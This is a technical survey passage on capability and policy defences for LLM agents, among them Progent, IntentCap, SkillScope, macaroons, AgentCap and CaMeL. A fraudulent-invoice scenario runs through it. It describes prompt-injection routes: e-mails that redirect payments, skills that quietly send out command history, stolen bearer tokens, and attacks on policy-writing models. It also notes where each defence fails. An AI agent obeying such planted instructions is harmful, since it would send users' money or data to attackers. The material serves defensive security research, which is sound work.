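In Progent, each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Forbid rules take priority, and a call that matches no rule fails. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the clerk's request and the list of tools, and drafts the first policy before the assistant reads any outside material.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the current policy.
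3. After a call, the model sees the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the policy might need to change.
4. If it might, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
5. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, compares the two policies.
6. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

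Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). To test this, the solver takes each tool in turn and checks, for all possible arguments **v**:

```
Φ_P′(v)  ⇒  Φ_P(v)
```

Φ is true when at least one allow rule matches the arguments and no forbid rule does.

Suppose the first policy allows payments of up to 500 to City Power, and the bill is for 184. A new policy that allows only a payment of 184 to City Power narrows the first, so it takes effect immediately. If the stranger's e-mail then leads the model to add another payee, the solver finds a payment that the new policy would allow and the old one did not, so the change has to wait. Replacing City Power with the stranger also counts as widening, even though the policy still has only one payee.

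The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An attacker might still benefit from shrinking it. A planted sentence could lead the model to lower the payment limit to zero, leaving the bill unpaid. If the first policy allowed payments to anyone, the model could also be led to restrict them to the stranger's account, since that too would shrink the set.

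### What the Progent tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and on ASB, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report, with charts, that task completion was maintained on both.

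In these tests, Progent approved every widening automatically to represent a careless user, which also turned off the protection of monotonic confinement. The 1.0% is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules even when some of its input was hostile, and is weak evidence of how much the solver contributed.

On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no later changes, cut attack success to 2.5%. Among the fully automatic settings, refusing every change that widened the policy gave the lowest rate. A careful human reviewer brought the rate to zero. Three attacks aimed at the policy writer, including one that told it to allow all tools, raised the rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

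Shi and colleagues don't claim that Progent stops attacks that use only the rights a task needs, and they left out of their tests two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. In most of the remaining ASB failures, the attacker's tool closely resembled a legitimate one in name and description. They doubt a person could tell the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that included this knowledge reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

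### IntentCap: a lease for the electricity bill

A Progent policy records which payees are allowed but not who suggested them. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a system called IntentCap that controls which source may fill each part of a grant. The grant is a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation. Applied to the electricity bill, their rules would give something like this:

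| Part of the lease | Value | Who or what may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | pay this month's electricity bill | the clerk |
| Document to read | the bill the clerk selected | the clerk |
| Payee | City Power, from the firm's list | the clerk |
| Approval and upper limit | one payment of up to 500 | the clerk |
| Order of steps | read the bill, pay it, file the receipt | the invoice skill |
| Callable operation and argument format | `pay(payee, amount)` | the payments tool's definition |
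| Credential scope | making payments from the firm's account | the payments tool's definition |
| Amount due | 184 | the text of the bill, within the clerk's limit |

The lease also has an expiry and a limit on delegation. The model may propose tighter limits than the clerk's, but not looser ones.

IntentCap labels each piece of text by its source, which can be a user message, a tool's response, or a skill or tool definition. A separate program reads the clerk's limits from structured fields, such as selected files and named payees. A language model drafts the lease, and a deterministic checker verifies that each value comes from a permitted source and that the lease stays within the clerk's limits. The checker marks the lease as used before the payment goes out.

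If the stranger's e-mail leads the model to draft a lease with a different payee, the checker refuses the lease because that payee isn't among the clerk's selections. If the clerk pastes the e-mail into the request, its origin becomes ambiguous, and the prototype doesn't let the pasted text fill any field that grants authority.

This protection requires the clerk to pick City Power from a list, much as in a powerbox, because the words "pay the electricity bill" don't identify a payee. A forged bill could still raise the amount as far as the clerk's limit.

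Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test sets, including AgentDojo, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they merged the four kinds of source into one trusted category, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This shows that most of the correct refusals in these cases depend on separating the sources, though many of the cases presumably count as violations because a value came from the wrong source.

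None of this gives an attack success rate or a task completion rate for a working agent. Zheng and colleagues leave end-to-end attacks and attacks on the labelling to future work. The labels matter because one that wrongly marked e-mail text as the clerk's choice would let the stranger choose the payee.

### Showing only the tools the next step needs

If the host withholds the payments tool until a payment is due, the agent can't call it while reading mail. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents a method for choosing the visible tools this way, called risk-aware causal gating. A person first describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk and any authorisation it requires. In the office, `pay` would be high-risk and require the fact `payment_confirmed`, which a separate confirmation tool could set after asking the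 clerk.

Before each step, the host does the following:

1. It searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current facts to the goal.
2. It selects the tools in that chain that could run now.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing.
4. If no tool remains, it offers the least risky trusted tool that can obtain the authorisation. If there is none, it stops and asks for outside help.

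A chain's score is its total cost plus λ times its total risk, where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. A larger λ makes the host accept a longer chain to avoid a dangerous tool. Iyer and Babu assume that the host also refuses calls to hidden tools.

They built a test, RiskGate, with 100 tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of those tasks, a dangerous tool looks useful before it is authorised, and each of these 80 tasks has three versions of a planted instruction. A simple program acted as the agent and followed every planted instruction whose tool was visible to it.

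| Tools shown to the agent | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 75% | 100% |
| Next useful tool, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

Seven hosted language models showed the same contrast on the 80 harder tasks. Attack success was 25% when the filter ignored risk and zero with gating, and every model completed all the tasks that required authorisation. This agreement is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Iyer and Babu had given 20 of the 80 tasks a dangerous shortcut, which accounts for the 25%, and gating removed the targeted tool before any model could choose it.

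The method depends on who can establish an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let planted text set the required facts, attack success returned to 25%. Their tool descriptions also look too permissive. In RiskGate, reading an e-mail can set both `recipient_confirmed` and `deletion_approved`, so an agent that has only read a message may meet the condition for deleting it. Iyer and Babu say such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but metadata can't show that the user wants to delete anything.

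Gating also doesn't restrict how a tool is used once it is authorised. When the clerk confirms the electricity payment, `pay` becomes visible, and the method doesn't check which account number the model enters.

### Skills that do more than the task

An installed skill can use whatever the session can, so hiding tools doesn't remove excess steps from the skill's own scripts. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks work sessions and draws a chart. When the user asks for a chart of the last week, the skill also directs the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside recipient.

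Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged for a request if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. The definition covers sensitive actions only, such as reading private data or running commands. Sending a report can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. SkillScope looks for such actions before the skill goes into use:

1. It maps the steps in `SKILL.md` and the operations in the scripts into one graph.
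2. A language model marks actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. For each route through the graph to a marked action, the model writes a user request that should trigger it.
4. SkillScope runs the skill twice in isolation for each request, once unchanged and once with the action disabled.
5. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.
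6. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that excessive actions run only when a request calls for them.

In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and raised six false alarms. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or almost 10%. A manual check of 300 of the flagged skills suggested that about 94% of the flags were correct. Over-privilege can come from careless design as well as malice, so these figures don't show how many skills are attacks.

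The rewriting reduced the cases in which an excessive action ran from 472 to 54, a fall of 88.56%. The revised skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when Wu and colleagues removed the actions instead. SkillScope had generated 249 working test requests for these skills, so the tasks were probably the ones that had shaped the rewriting. The experiment doesn't measure attack success, since no attacker planted instructions in the material the agent read.

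Most of the new restrictions are sentences in `SKILL.md`, so unlike the checks in Progent and IntentCap, they work only if the agent's own model follows them. Excessive actions still ran in 13 of the 95 rewritten skills. Wu and colleagues attribute some of these failures to restrictions that the model missed among long instructions.

### When a model writes its own limits

Progent, IntentCap and SkillScope all use a language model to help decide what an agent may do. An e-mail that misleads the agent might also mislead the model that writes its rules. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for both jobs in their main tests, which could increase this risk because a sentence that fools one copy may well fool the other. They also tried other models for writing the rules, and attack success on AgentDojo stayed below 5% with each.

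Progent's main defence is to write the first policy before the model sees any outside text. But the solver only compares each policy with the one before it, so if the first draft lets the assistant pay anyone, the solver never reports that as excessive. A person can review the first draft, but the automatic settings accept it without review. Progent also relies on the user's request being harmless, which it may not be if the clerk has pasted in an e-mail.

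IntentCap has a firmer starting point because the clerk's selections set a limit that the model drafting the lease can't exceed. SkillScope has the weakest answer to the circularity because the agent's model still interprets the final restrictions, even though SkillScope requires its models to cite evidence for their judgements and runs each skill to test those judgements. Iyer and Babu avoid the circularity by having people describe the tools, and they warn that generating the descriptions automatically would give attackers a new target.

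For the electricity bill, the firm could combine several of these methods. A developer would forbid large payments, the clerk would choose the payee, and a model could draft the remaining rules, which could only narrow what the developer and the clerk had allowed. If the model made a mistake, the bill might go unpaid or City Power might receive the wrong amount, but the agent still could not pay the stranger's account.

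## Capabilities as signed tokens for agents and sub-agents

Once a capability leaves the firm's computer, it usually takes the form of a cryptographic token, a message that only someone with the right secret could have produced. If the assistant wants a sub-agent on another machine to pay a bill, the payments company needs such a token because it can't check a table of capabilities on the firm's computer.

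A signed token prevents programs from forging rights, but it lacks some of the protection of a C-list. Anyone who sees a token can copy it, and no kernel controls where it goes, so it can be passed on in an e-mail, a log file or a chat message, as in the older model of capabilities as keys.

Web services have long used bearer tokens, such as login cookies and most access keys, which work for whoever presents them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) argues that these tokens usually grant unconditional authority, so a thief gets all the access the owner had. It proposes the macaroon, a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, that later holders cannot remove.

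### How a macaroon works

The construction uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new text, and the code does not reveal the key. The service that issues the macaroon has a root key K and gives the macaroon a public identifier, *id*, from which it can later find K. The rest is a chain:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
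sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)        for i = 1, …, n

macaroon = (id, caveat₁, …, caveatₙ, sₙ)
```

Each code is the key for the next step, and the macaroon contains only the last one. To add a caveat, the holder computes HMAC(sₙ, new caveat) and replaces sₙ with the result. To remove the last caveat, the holder would have to recover sₙ₋₁ by working backwards through HMAC. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the code it received.

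Suppose the assistant's host holds a macaroon for paying the firm's suppliers. At 10:00 the assistant asks a sub-agent to pay a bill from one of them, Alder Paper, and the host adds three caveats:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "firm-5127")               the host has this code
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = Alder Paper")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 80 EUR")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time ≤ 10:05")            the sub-agent gets this code
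```

The host sends the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, without contacting the payments company. At 10:03 the sub-agent requests a payment of 74 euros. The company finds K, recomputes s₃ and checks each caveat against the request. The payment goes through, but the same request would fail at 10:06.

The sub-agent can't delete the time limit, because it would need s₂. If it changes 80 to 800, the company's calculation gives a different code. It can add "amount ≤ 500", but this has no effect because every caveat must hold. It can also add "amount ≤ 50" and pass the more restricted token to a third agent.

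The amount caveat limits each payment but not the total, so the sub-agent could make ten payments of 80 euros before 10:05. Limiting the total requires a caveat that the company interprets as a cap on combined spending. The company also has to record what has been spent, because a macaroon doesn't change when it is used.

A macaroon that doesn't restrict operations will cover any that the service adds later, just as the payment token already covered `add_payee`. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a read-only storage service that later adds `delete`. They suggest that the service either refuse the new operation for all existing macaroons or put a version number in each macaroon from the start.

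### Caveats that another service confirms

A caveat can make a stolen macaroon less useful. For example, it might require requests to come from a particular network address, or to include a signature made with a particular private key, which someone who copied only the macaroon would not have.

A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose the firm has its own approval service, which the payments company knows nothing about:

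1. The assistant's host chooses a random key R. It encrypts R and the condition "the clerk approved this payment" for the approval service. It encrypts R a second time under the macaroon's current code, and adds both encrypted texts as a caveat.
2. The sub-agent's host sends the first text to the approval service, which decrypts it and asks the clerk.
3. If the clerk agrees, the approval service issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain starts from R. It may add its own caveats, such as an expiry one minute later.
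4. The sub-agent's host binds the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their codes together, and sends both. Binding prevents a dishonest recipient from reusing the discharge elsewhere.
5. The payments company recomputes the main chain, which gives it the code it needs to decrypt R, and then checks the discharge.

The firm can thus require the clerk's approval without asking the payments company to connect to anything, but the company must support macaroons and this kind of caveat.

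HMAC made all this fast. On a processor that was already old in 2014, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for a new RSA key pair. Newer signature schemes are much faster than RSA at signing and creating keys, so speed is now a weaker argument for macaroons. Their main disadvantage is still that only the issuing service can check an HMAC macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could create a macaroon with no caveats.

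### Which tokens the holder can narrow

Biscuit, a newer token format, removes that disadvantage by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block with its private key, and any system with the matching public key can verify it. The block also contains a throwaway public key, whose private key is carried in the token. To narrow the token's permissions, the holder signs a new block with that private key and includes a new throwaway key pair for the next holder. A holder can also seal the token to prevent anyone from adding more blocks.

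Biscuit's conditions are written in Datalog, a small logic language, which makes them more flexible but means that narrowing a token depends on correct evaluation as well as sound signatures. According to the documentation for *biscuit-haskell*, a Biscuit library on Hackage, only the first block is signed with the issuer's key, and the Datalog evaluation rules ensure that later blocks only restrict the token. If a sub-agent adds the statement "this agent is an administrator", the verifier must not treat it as the issuer's statement.

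MCP uses OAuth access tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorisation optional and applies its rules to servers that the host reaches over the web. The host sends the token in a header with every request. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and it may not accept or forward tokens meant for others. If the payments company also makes this check, a dishonest tool server can't use the firm's mailbox token there.

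However, the specification gives the holder no way to narrow a token. To give a sub-agent less authority than the assistant has, the host must request another token from the authorisation server, and can choose only from the scopes that server offers. A payments company might offer a scope for making payments, but probably not one for paying Alder Paper up to 80 euros before 10:05.

The specified procedure for changing scopes mostly widens them. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can name the missing scope when it refuses the call. The host should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from repeated logins, but over a long session the token can accumulate rights from every task the assistant has done.

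| Token | Can the holder narrow it without the issuer? | Who can verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC macaroon | yes | the issuing service |
| Biscuit | yes, until someone seals it | anyone with the issuer's public key |
| OAuth token under MCP | no | the MCP server it is meant for |

OAuth has the advantage of being a common standard. Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, but shows that they can carry OAuth's usual fields, such as scope and expiry, as caveats. Biscuit has its own specification, which volunteers and companies develop as an Eclipse Foundation project.

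Narrowing a token without contacting its issuer isn't always an advantage. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, uses macaroons because asking a central identity service for a token at every step creates a bottleneck. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead uses a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues a narrower token for each step, ties it to one agent and checks every tool call. The broker blocked four attacks, including the use of a stolen token, that all succeeded against an ordinary agent runtime. Its designers also chose the attacks, so the result shows only that the broker handles the cases they had in mind.

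The broker has a record of every delegation, whereas a macaroon's caveats don't show who added them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an untested proposal, calls for every delegation to remain traceable to the person who started the work. For a small firm, the broker's record is probably worth one extra message per sub-agent, since the message is likely to take far less time than the language model.

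### AgentCap: a token for each approved call

*AgentCap* describes a system in which a wrapper around the MCP tools sends each call the model proposes to a policy engine, which either refuses the call or issues a short-lived token. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool server.

The token has thirteen fields, which the policy engine signs:

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
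| token identifier, reference to an audit record | link the token to the decision behind it |
| agent, session | limit who may use it, and where |
| action, resource, declared intent | specify the right and its stated purpose |
| time of issue, expiry, call budget | limit how long and how often it works |
| trust score at issue, prerequisites, forbidden combinations | record the conditions that applied |

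The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox.
2. The requested capability is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
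7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination in that session.

The fourth condition is weaker than it looks because the model supplies the intent. A misled model can label a payment to the stranger as a bill payment. The third condition stops this payment. The policy marks the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from e-mails and documents as untrusted. The engine refuses a protected argument that appears only in untrusted text, even if it is a genuine new supplier's account number.

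The gateway verifies the signature without contacting the policy engine. It then checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that enough budget remains, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource match the call. A stolen token should therefore fail if another agent presents it, and the count of calls prevents the repeated payments that the three macaroon caveats allowed.

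In a sample banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The intent must be to pay a bill or send a payment, the trust score must be at least 0.8, and the agent must already hold a token for `get_balance`. The recipient is a protected argument. The policy also lets a supervisor agent delegate to a worker, to a maximum depth of three. An agent whose trust score falls below 0.3 loses all its tokens and goes into a sandbox.

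### What an AgentCap agent can hand on

Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the call budget, *e* the expiry and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if:

```
a′ = a     r′ = r     b′ ≤ b     e′ ≤ e     d′ < d
```

Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. The gateway follows the chain back to the policy engine's original token and checks every signature and limit. The depth must decrease with each delegation, so no chain can continue indefinitely.

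The action and resource stay fixed, and the supervisor can reduce only the budget, lifetime and depth. It can also restrict the worker to a set sequence of steps, but it cannot narrow "make transfers from the bank account" to "pay Alder Paper up to 80 euros". The budget limits the number of calls, not the amount of money, and the token has no field for a payee or an amount. To express the macaroon example, the policy's author would need to define a separate resource for payments to Alder Paper in advance. This works much better for an office with ten suppliers than for one that gains new suppliers every week.

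The trust score starts at 0.8 by default and changes as the agent works. A normal outcome raises a score *t* to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and an anomalous one multiplies it by 0.7. Three anomalies in a row lower the default score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses the right to make changes after the second anomaly and goes into the sandbox after the third.

Refused calls count as anomalies, which gives an attacker a way to stop the firm's work. Suppose the stranger's e-mail leads the assistant to propose one payment to his account. The policy engine blocks the payment, but the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56. With the sample policy's threshold of 0.8, the assistant would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay anyone again, and the firm's bills would go unpaid in the meantime.

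*AgentCap* tested 23 combinations of trust settings. The agent went into the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and one legitimate request in each trial still succeeded. The trials don't show how often a hostile message could block ordinary work.

### How AgentCap performed

The main tests used all of AgentDojo (97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked cases) and all 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in tool results. The figures below are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the fall in percentage points when there was no attack.

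| Test and model | Attack success without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without → with | Fall in completion, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 5.9 |

Each condition ran only once, so chance could explain the small differences in completion on AgentDojo under attack, but the drops in attack success are far too large for that. On InjecAgent, though, the firm would complete noticeably less of its legitimate work with the protection in place.

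The two zeros partly reflect how GPT-5.4 behaved. *AgentCap* attributes the remaining successes with GPT-4o to attacks that required only a text reply, arguments that the policy didn't protect, and protected arguments whose values came through unlabelled fields. The policies stayed the same for GPT-5.4, so the last two gaps were still there. GPT-5.4 didn't make the calls that would have exploited them, but a different attack might have led it to do so.

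People wrote the policies before the runs, using the tool descriptions and the tests' user tasks. They wrote no rules against particular attacks, but they knew from the user tasks what legitimate work would look like. An office writing its policy in advance would not know this.

The comparison with Progent involves two differences, because the systems enforce rules differently and AgentCap relies on human preparation, while a language model drafts Progent's rules during each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 78.35% of harmless tasks and 74.88% of tasks under attack, against Progent's 68.04% and 59.64%. *AgentCap* also reports a lower attack success rate than Progent with both models. The 1.0% attack success rate that Shi and colleagues reported for Progent can't be compared directly with AgentCap's 5.09%, because they left out two travel attacks that *AgentCap* restored.

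Neither test set measures delegation between agents, which *AgentCap* tests in small scripted scenarios. The system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another scenario, it blocked all three malicious calls, while a version that limited only lifetime and number of calls let through eight calls before reaching its call limit. These results confirm that the checks work as designed.

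Tokens add very little delay at run time. The median time was 67 microseconds to issue a token, 80 microseconds to check it, and 151 microseconds to check a three-level chain. Writing a correct policy takes much longer. In one sample policy, the system's analysis tool found that nobody could use `delete_customer` because its prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations.

### Keeping the token away from the model

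A model can repeat anything in its input. If the assistant's macaroon appears there, a planted sentence might lead the model to include it in an e-mail, a search query or a message to a sub-agent. The macaroon might also remain in a saved conversation long after the task ends. Anyone who obtains a copy of a bearer token can use it.

The model has no need to see the token. Under MCP's rules, the token travels in a header that the host adds, separate from the arguments that the model writes. The host can give the model an opaque handle instead, a short label that refers to a token in a table the model cannot read:

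```
assistant's table:    pay-1 → macaroon ending in s₀
sub-agent's table:    pay-1 → macaroon ending in s₃
```

The assistant's model writes a request to delegate `pay-1`, limited to Alder Paper, 80 euros and five minutes. The host adds these limits as caveats and puts the new macaroon in the sub-agent's table. If the sub-agent runs on another host, the assistant's host sends the macaroon there over an encrypted connection, outside the messages that the two models exchange. When the sub-agent's model asks to pay with `pay-1`, its host looks up the macaroon and attaches it.

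The same label refers to different rights in the two tables, like a position in a C-list, and the stranger gains nothing if the model sends him the label. This restores some of the control over transfers that was lost with tokens, at least between hosts that follow the scheme.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses "handle" for identifiers such as a shopping basket number. It recommends them for carrying information between calls now that the July revision has removed sessions. The model is meant to see these handles, so if a server accepts one alone as proof of access, the handle becomes a bearer token that is already in the model's input.

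Under MCP, local tool servers should take credentials from their environment, often from environment variables that the host sets when it starts them. If the host starts the assistant's shell with the same variables, one command that lists them puts every credential into the model's input. The host should therefore give each server only its own credentials and give the shell none.

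## Misuse of authority the agent rightly holds

Keeping the payment token away from the model makes the token hard to steal, but the agent can still use it to pay the wrong person. Suppose a clerk writes "pay this morning's invoices", and the host gives the agent a valid capability to make payments until noon. One invoice looks like a bill from Alder Paper, a real supplier, but it comes from a stranger and gives the stranger's account number. The agent copies the number into a payment call, and the payments company finds nothing wrong because the token is genuine, the right agent is presenting it, and the amount is within the limit.

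Nobody forged, stole or widened a capability. Only the account number is wrong, and it is data.

### Narrowing at each delegation

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, claims that attenuation "forecloses the classical Confused Deputy problem". The design treats whoever requests an action as a whole chain of delegations, such as the clerk, the assistant and a sub-agent. Each member of the chain can hold only capabilities that the one before it held. If Kᵢ is the set of unexpired capabilities at step *i*, the last agent in the chain can use only

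```
K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ
```

This prevents some confused deputy problems. If a trainee with no right to make payments asks the assistant to pay a bill, the payment fails because `pay` is missing from the trainee's set and therefore from K\*.

Intersecting the capability sets doesn't stop the stranger. The clerk's set is {read mail, write folder, pay} and the assistant's is {read mail, pay}, so K\* still contains `pay`. The stranger isn't in the delegation chain, because he neither delegated nor received any capability. The intersection can also remove too much. It would have protected the billing file from Hardy's compiler, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because the users who ran the compiler had no right to the statistics file.

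In Tallam's example of an attack by e-mail, the defence relies largely on checks other than attenuation. The e-mail tells an assistant to forward the finance team's messages to an outside address. Attenuation prevents this only if the user has no right to send such messages. Otherwise, a separate rule has to forbid a session that has read confidential material from sending anything outside. A similar rule against making payments after reading outside mail would block payment of genuine invoices as well as fraudulent ones.

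The design also lets a capability restrict the arguments of a call, so the firm could attach a list of approved accounts. The list itself would stop the stranger, while attenuation would only prevent a sub-agent from bypassing it. Tallam argues for the design's properties informally and tests only the core of the policy engine, without an agent under attack.

### Which confused deputies capabilities prevent

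Rajani, Garg and Rezk believe their 2016 paper, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gives the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks. They use a very small programming language in which each piece of code runs in a region with a certain level of authority, and each memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if the code's region ranks at least as high as the location's owner. In the capability version of the language, code can't hold a write reference to a location it isn't allowed to write to.

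Take the locations that an attacker wants to change. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of these statements is true of each location when the program ends:

- The attacker had no control, because the final value would have been the same with any other attacking code.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly, and so didn't need a deputy.

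Capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler, in which the user designates the file to overwrite. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation.

Rajani and colleagues then give a program that capabilities don't protect. Trusted code copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one he can't. The code legitimately holds the reference for writing to the second location, and the attacker supplies only the value. They compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a web server to pass hostile input to a database. The false invoice works the same way, with the e-mail as the first location and the payment order as the second.

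An attacker may not need to supply the value. In another of their examples, trusted code writes either 41 or 42, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls. Similarly, an attacker's e-mail could lead the assistant to pay a genuine bill twice.

Rajani and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, capabilities prevent every attack that fits their definition. Here, a location is sensitive if the attacker wants to change it but has no right to write to it.

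1. At the start, no code in a trusted region contains a write reference to a sensitive location. A region is trusted here if the attacker's region doesn't rank at or above it.
2. At the start, no memory location contains such a reference either.

The first condition and the definition both exempt "endorsed" regions, whose authors deliberately let outsiders influence them. For example, the user's source file is supposed to affect the size of the compiler's bill. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these regions handle outside influence safely.

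The conditions work because they prevent trusted code outside the endorsed regions from ever obtaining a write reference to a sensitive location. Nobody can trick that code into writing there, but it can't make legitimate writes there either. The assistant, for example, could not pay the false invoice because it could not make any payments. Rajani and colleagues say that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

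Provenance tracking labels each value with the least trusted source that contributed to it. Before a write, the system compares the label with the location's owner and refuses the write if the value isn't trustworthy enough. Explicit tracking follows only the values that code reads and copies. Full tracking also records which values determined the path the program took.

| Case | Capabilities | Explicit tracking | Full tracking |
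|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses which location the code writes to | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| The attacker chooses the value | does not stop it | stops it | stops it |
| The attacker's value decides which of two fixed values the code writes | does not stop it | does not stop it | stops it |
| A harmless program makes a similar choice from less trusted data, with no attacker | allows it | allows it | refuses it |

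Full tracking prevents every attack in the model even without the two conditions, although it still exempts endorsed code. The last row shows its drawback, which is much worse with a language model because anything in the input may affect anything in the output. Once the language model has read the stranger's e-mail, full tracking would mark all its later payment requests as untrusted. AgentCap avoids this by checking only whether a protected argument appears in trusted text, while Agent libOS labels everything that its runtime combines.

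### CaMeL: plan first, then read the mail

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model that plans the actions never reads the e-mail. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a design with two models, an interpreter and a set of policies:

1. The planning model reads the clerk's request, which CaMeL assumes is harmless, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
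2. The interpreter runs this program.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and has to return values in a fixed format, such as an account number and an amount.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with rules about who may receive it. Values computed from it carry the tags too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function written for that tool checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

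For the Alder Paper invoice, the planning model might write:

```
mail = find_email("Alder Paper invoice")
bill = extract(mail, account=text, amount=number)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

Nothing in the e-mail can add a line to this program. The stranger can still choose the value of `bill.account`, but the value's tag shows that it came from an e-mail, so the policy for `pay` can refuse it.

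By default, CaMeL refuses every call that has untrusted data in its arguments. It would therefore refuse genuine invoices too. A more useful policy would accept an amount from an e-mail, up to a limit, but require the account to come from the firm's own records. The planning model could then write:

```
payee = supplier_list("Alder Paper")
pay(payee.account, bill.amount)
```

The false invoice could now make the firm pay Alder Paper money it doesn't owe, but it couldn't make the firm pay the stranger.

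The "capabilities" in CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") are the tags, which describe values but don't grant access. The policy function uses a value's tags to determine how to handle it. The program still calls `pay` by name, and the interpreter has the right to make the payment. CaMeL is therefore much closer to provenance tracking than to a C-list, which is why it can stop an attack that capabilities in the older sense don't stop.

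### How well CaMeL works

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Tallam later reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The two figures for CaMeL probably come from different versions of the original paper.

How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists CaMeL's published results for each of AgentDojo's four domains. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each domain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three of the domains but only 1.4% in travel. Across the two models, there was one successful attack in 1,926 trials.

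Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much worse results when they ran CaMeL to compare it with their own system. On AgentDojo, the worst type of attack succeeded against CaMeL 0.3% of the time with a Qwen model, 28.1% with a DeepSeek model and 36.1% with a GPT model. On AgentDyn, another test of attacks on agents, CaMeL completed no tasks with two of the models and 3.75% of tasks with the third. The high attack rates are hard to reconcile with one success in 1,926. Li and colleagues used different models and reported only the worst type of attack, and they may have set up CaMeL less well than its own developers would.

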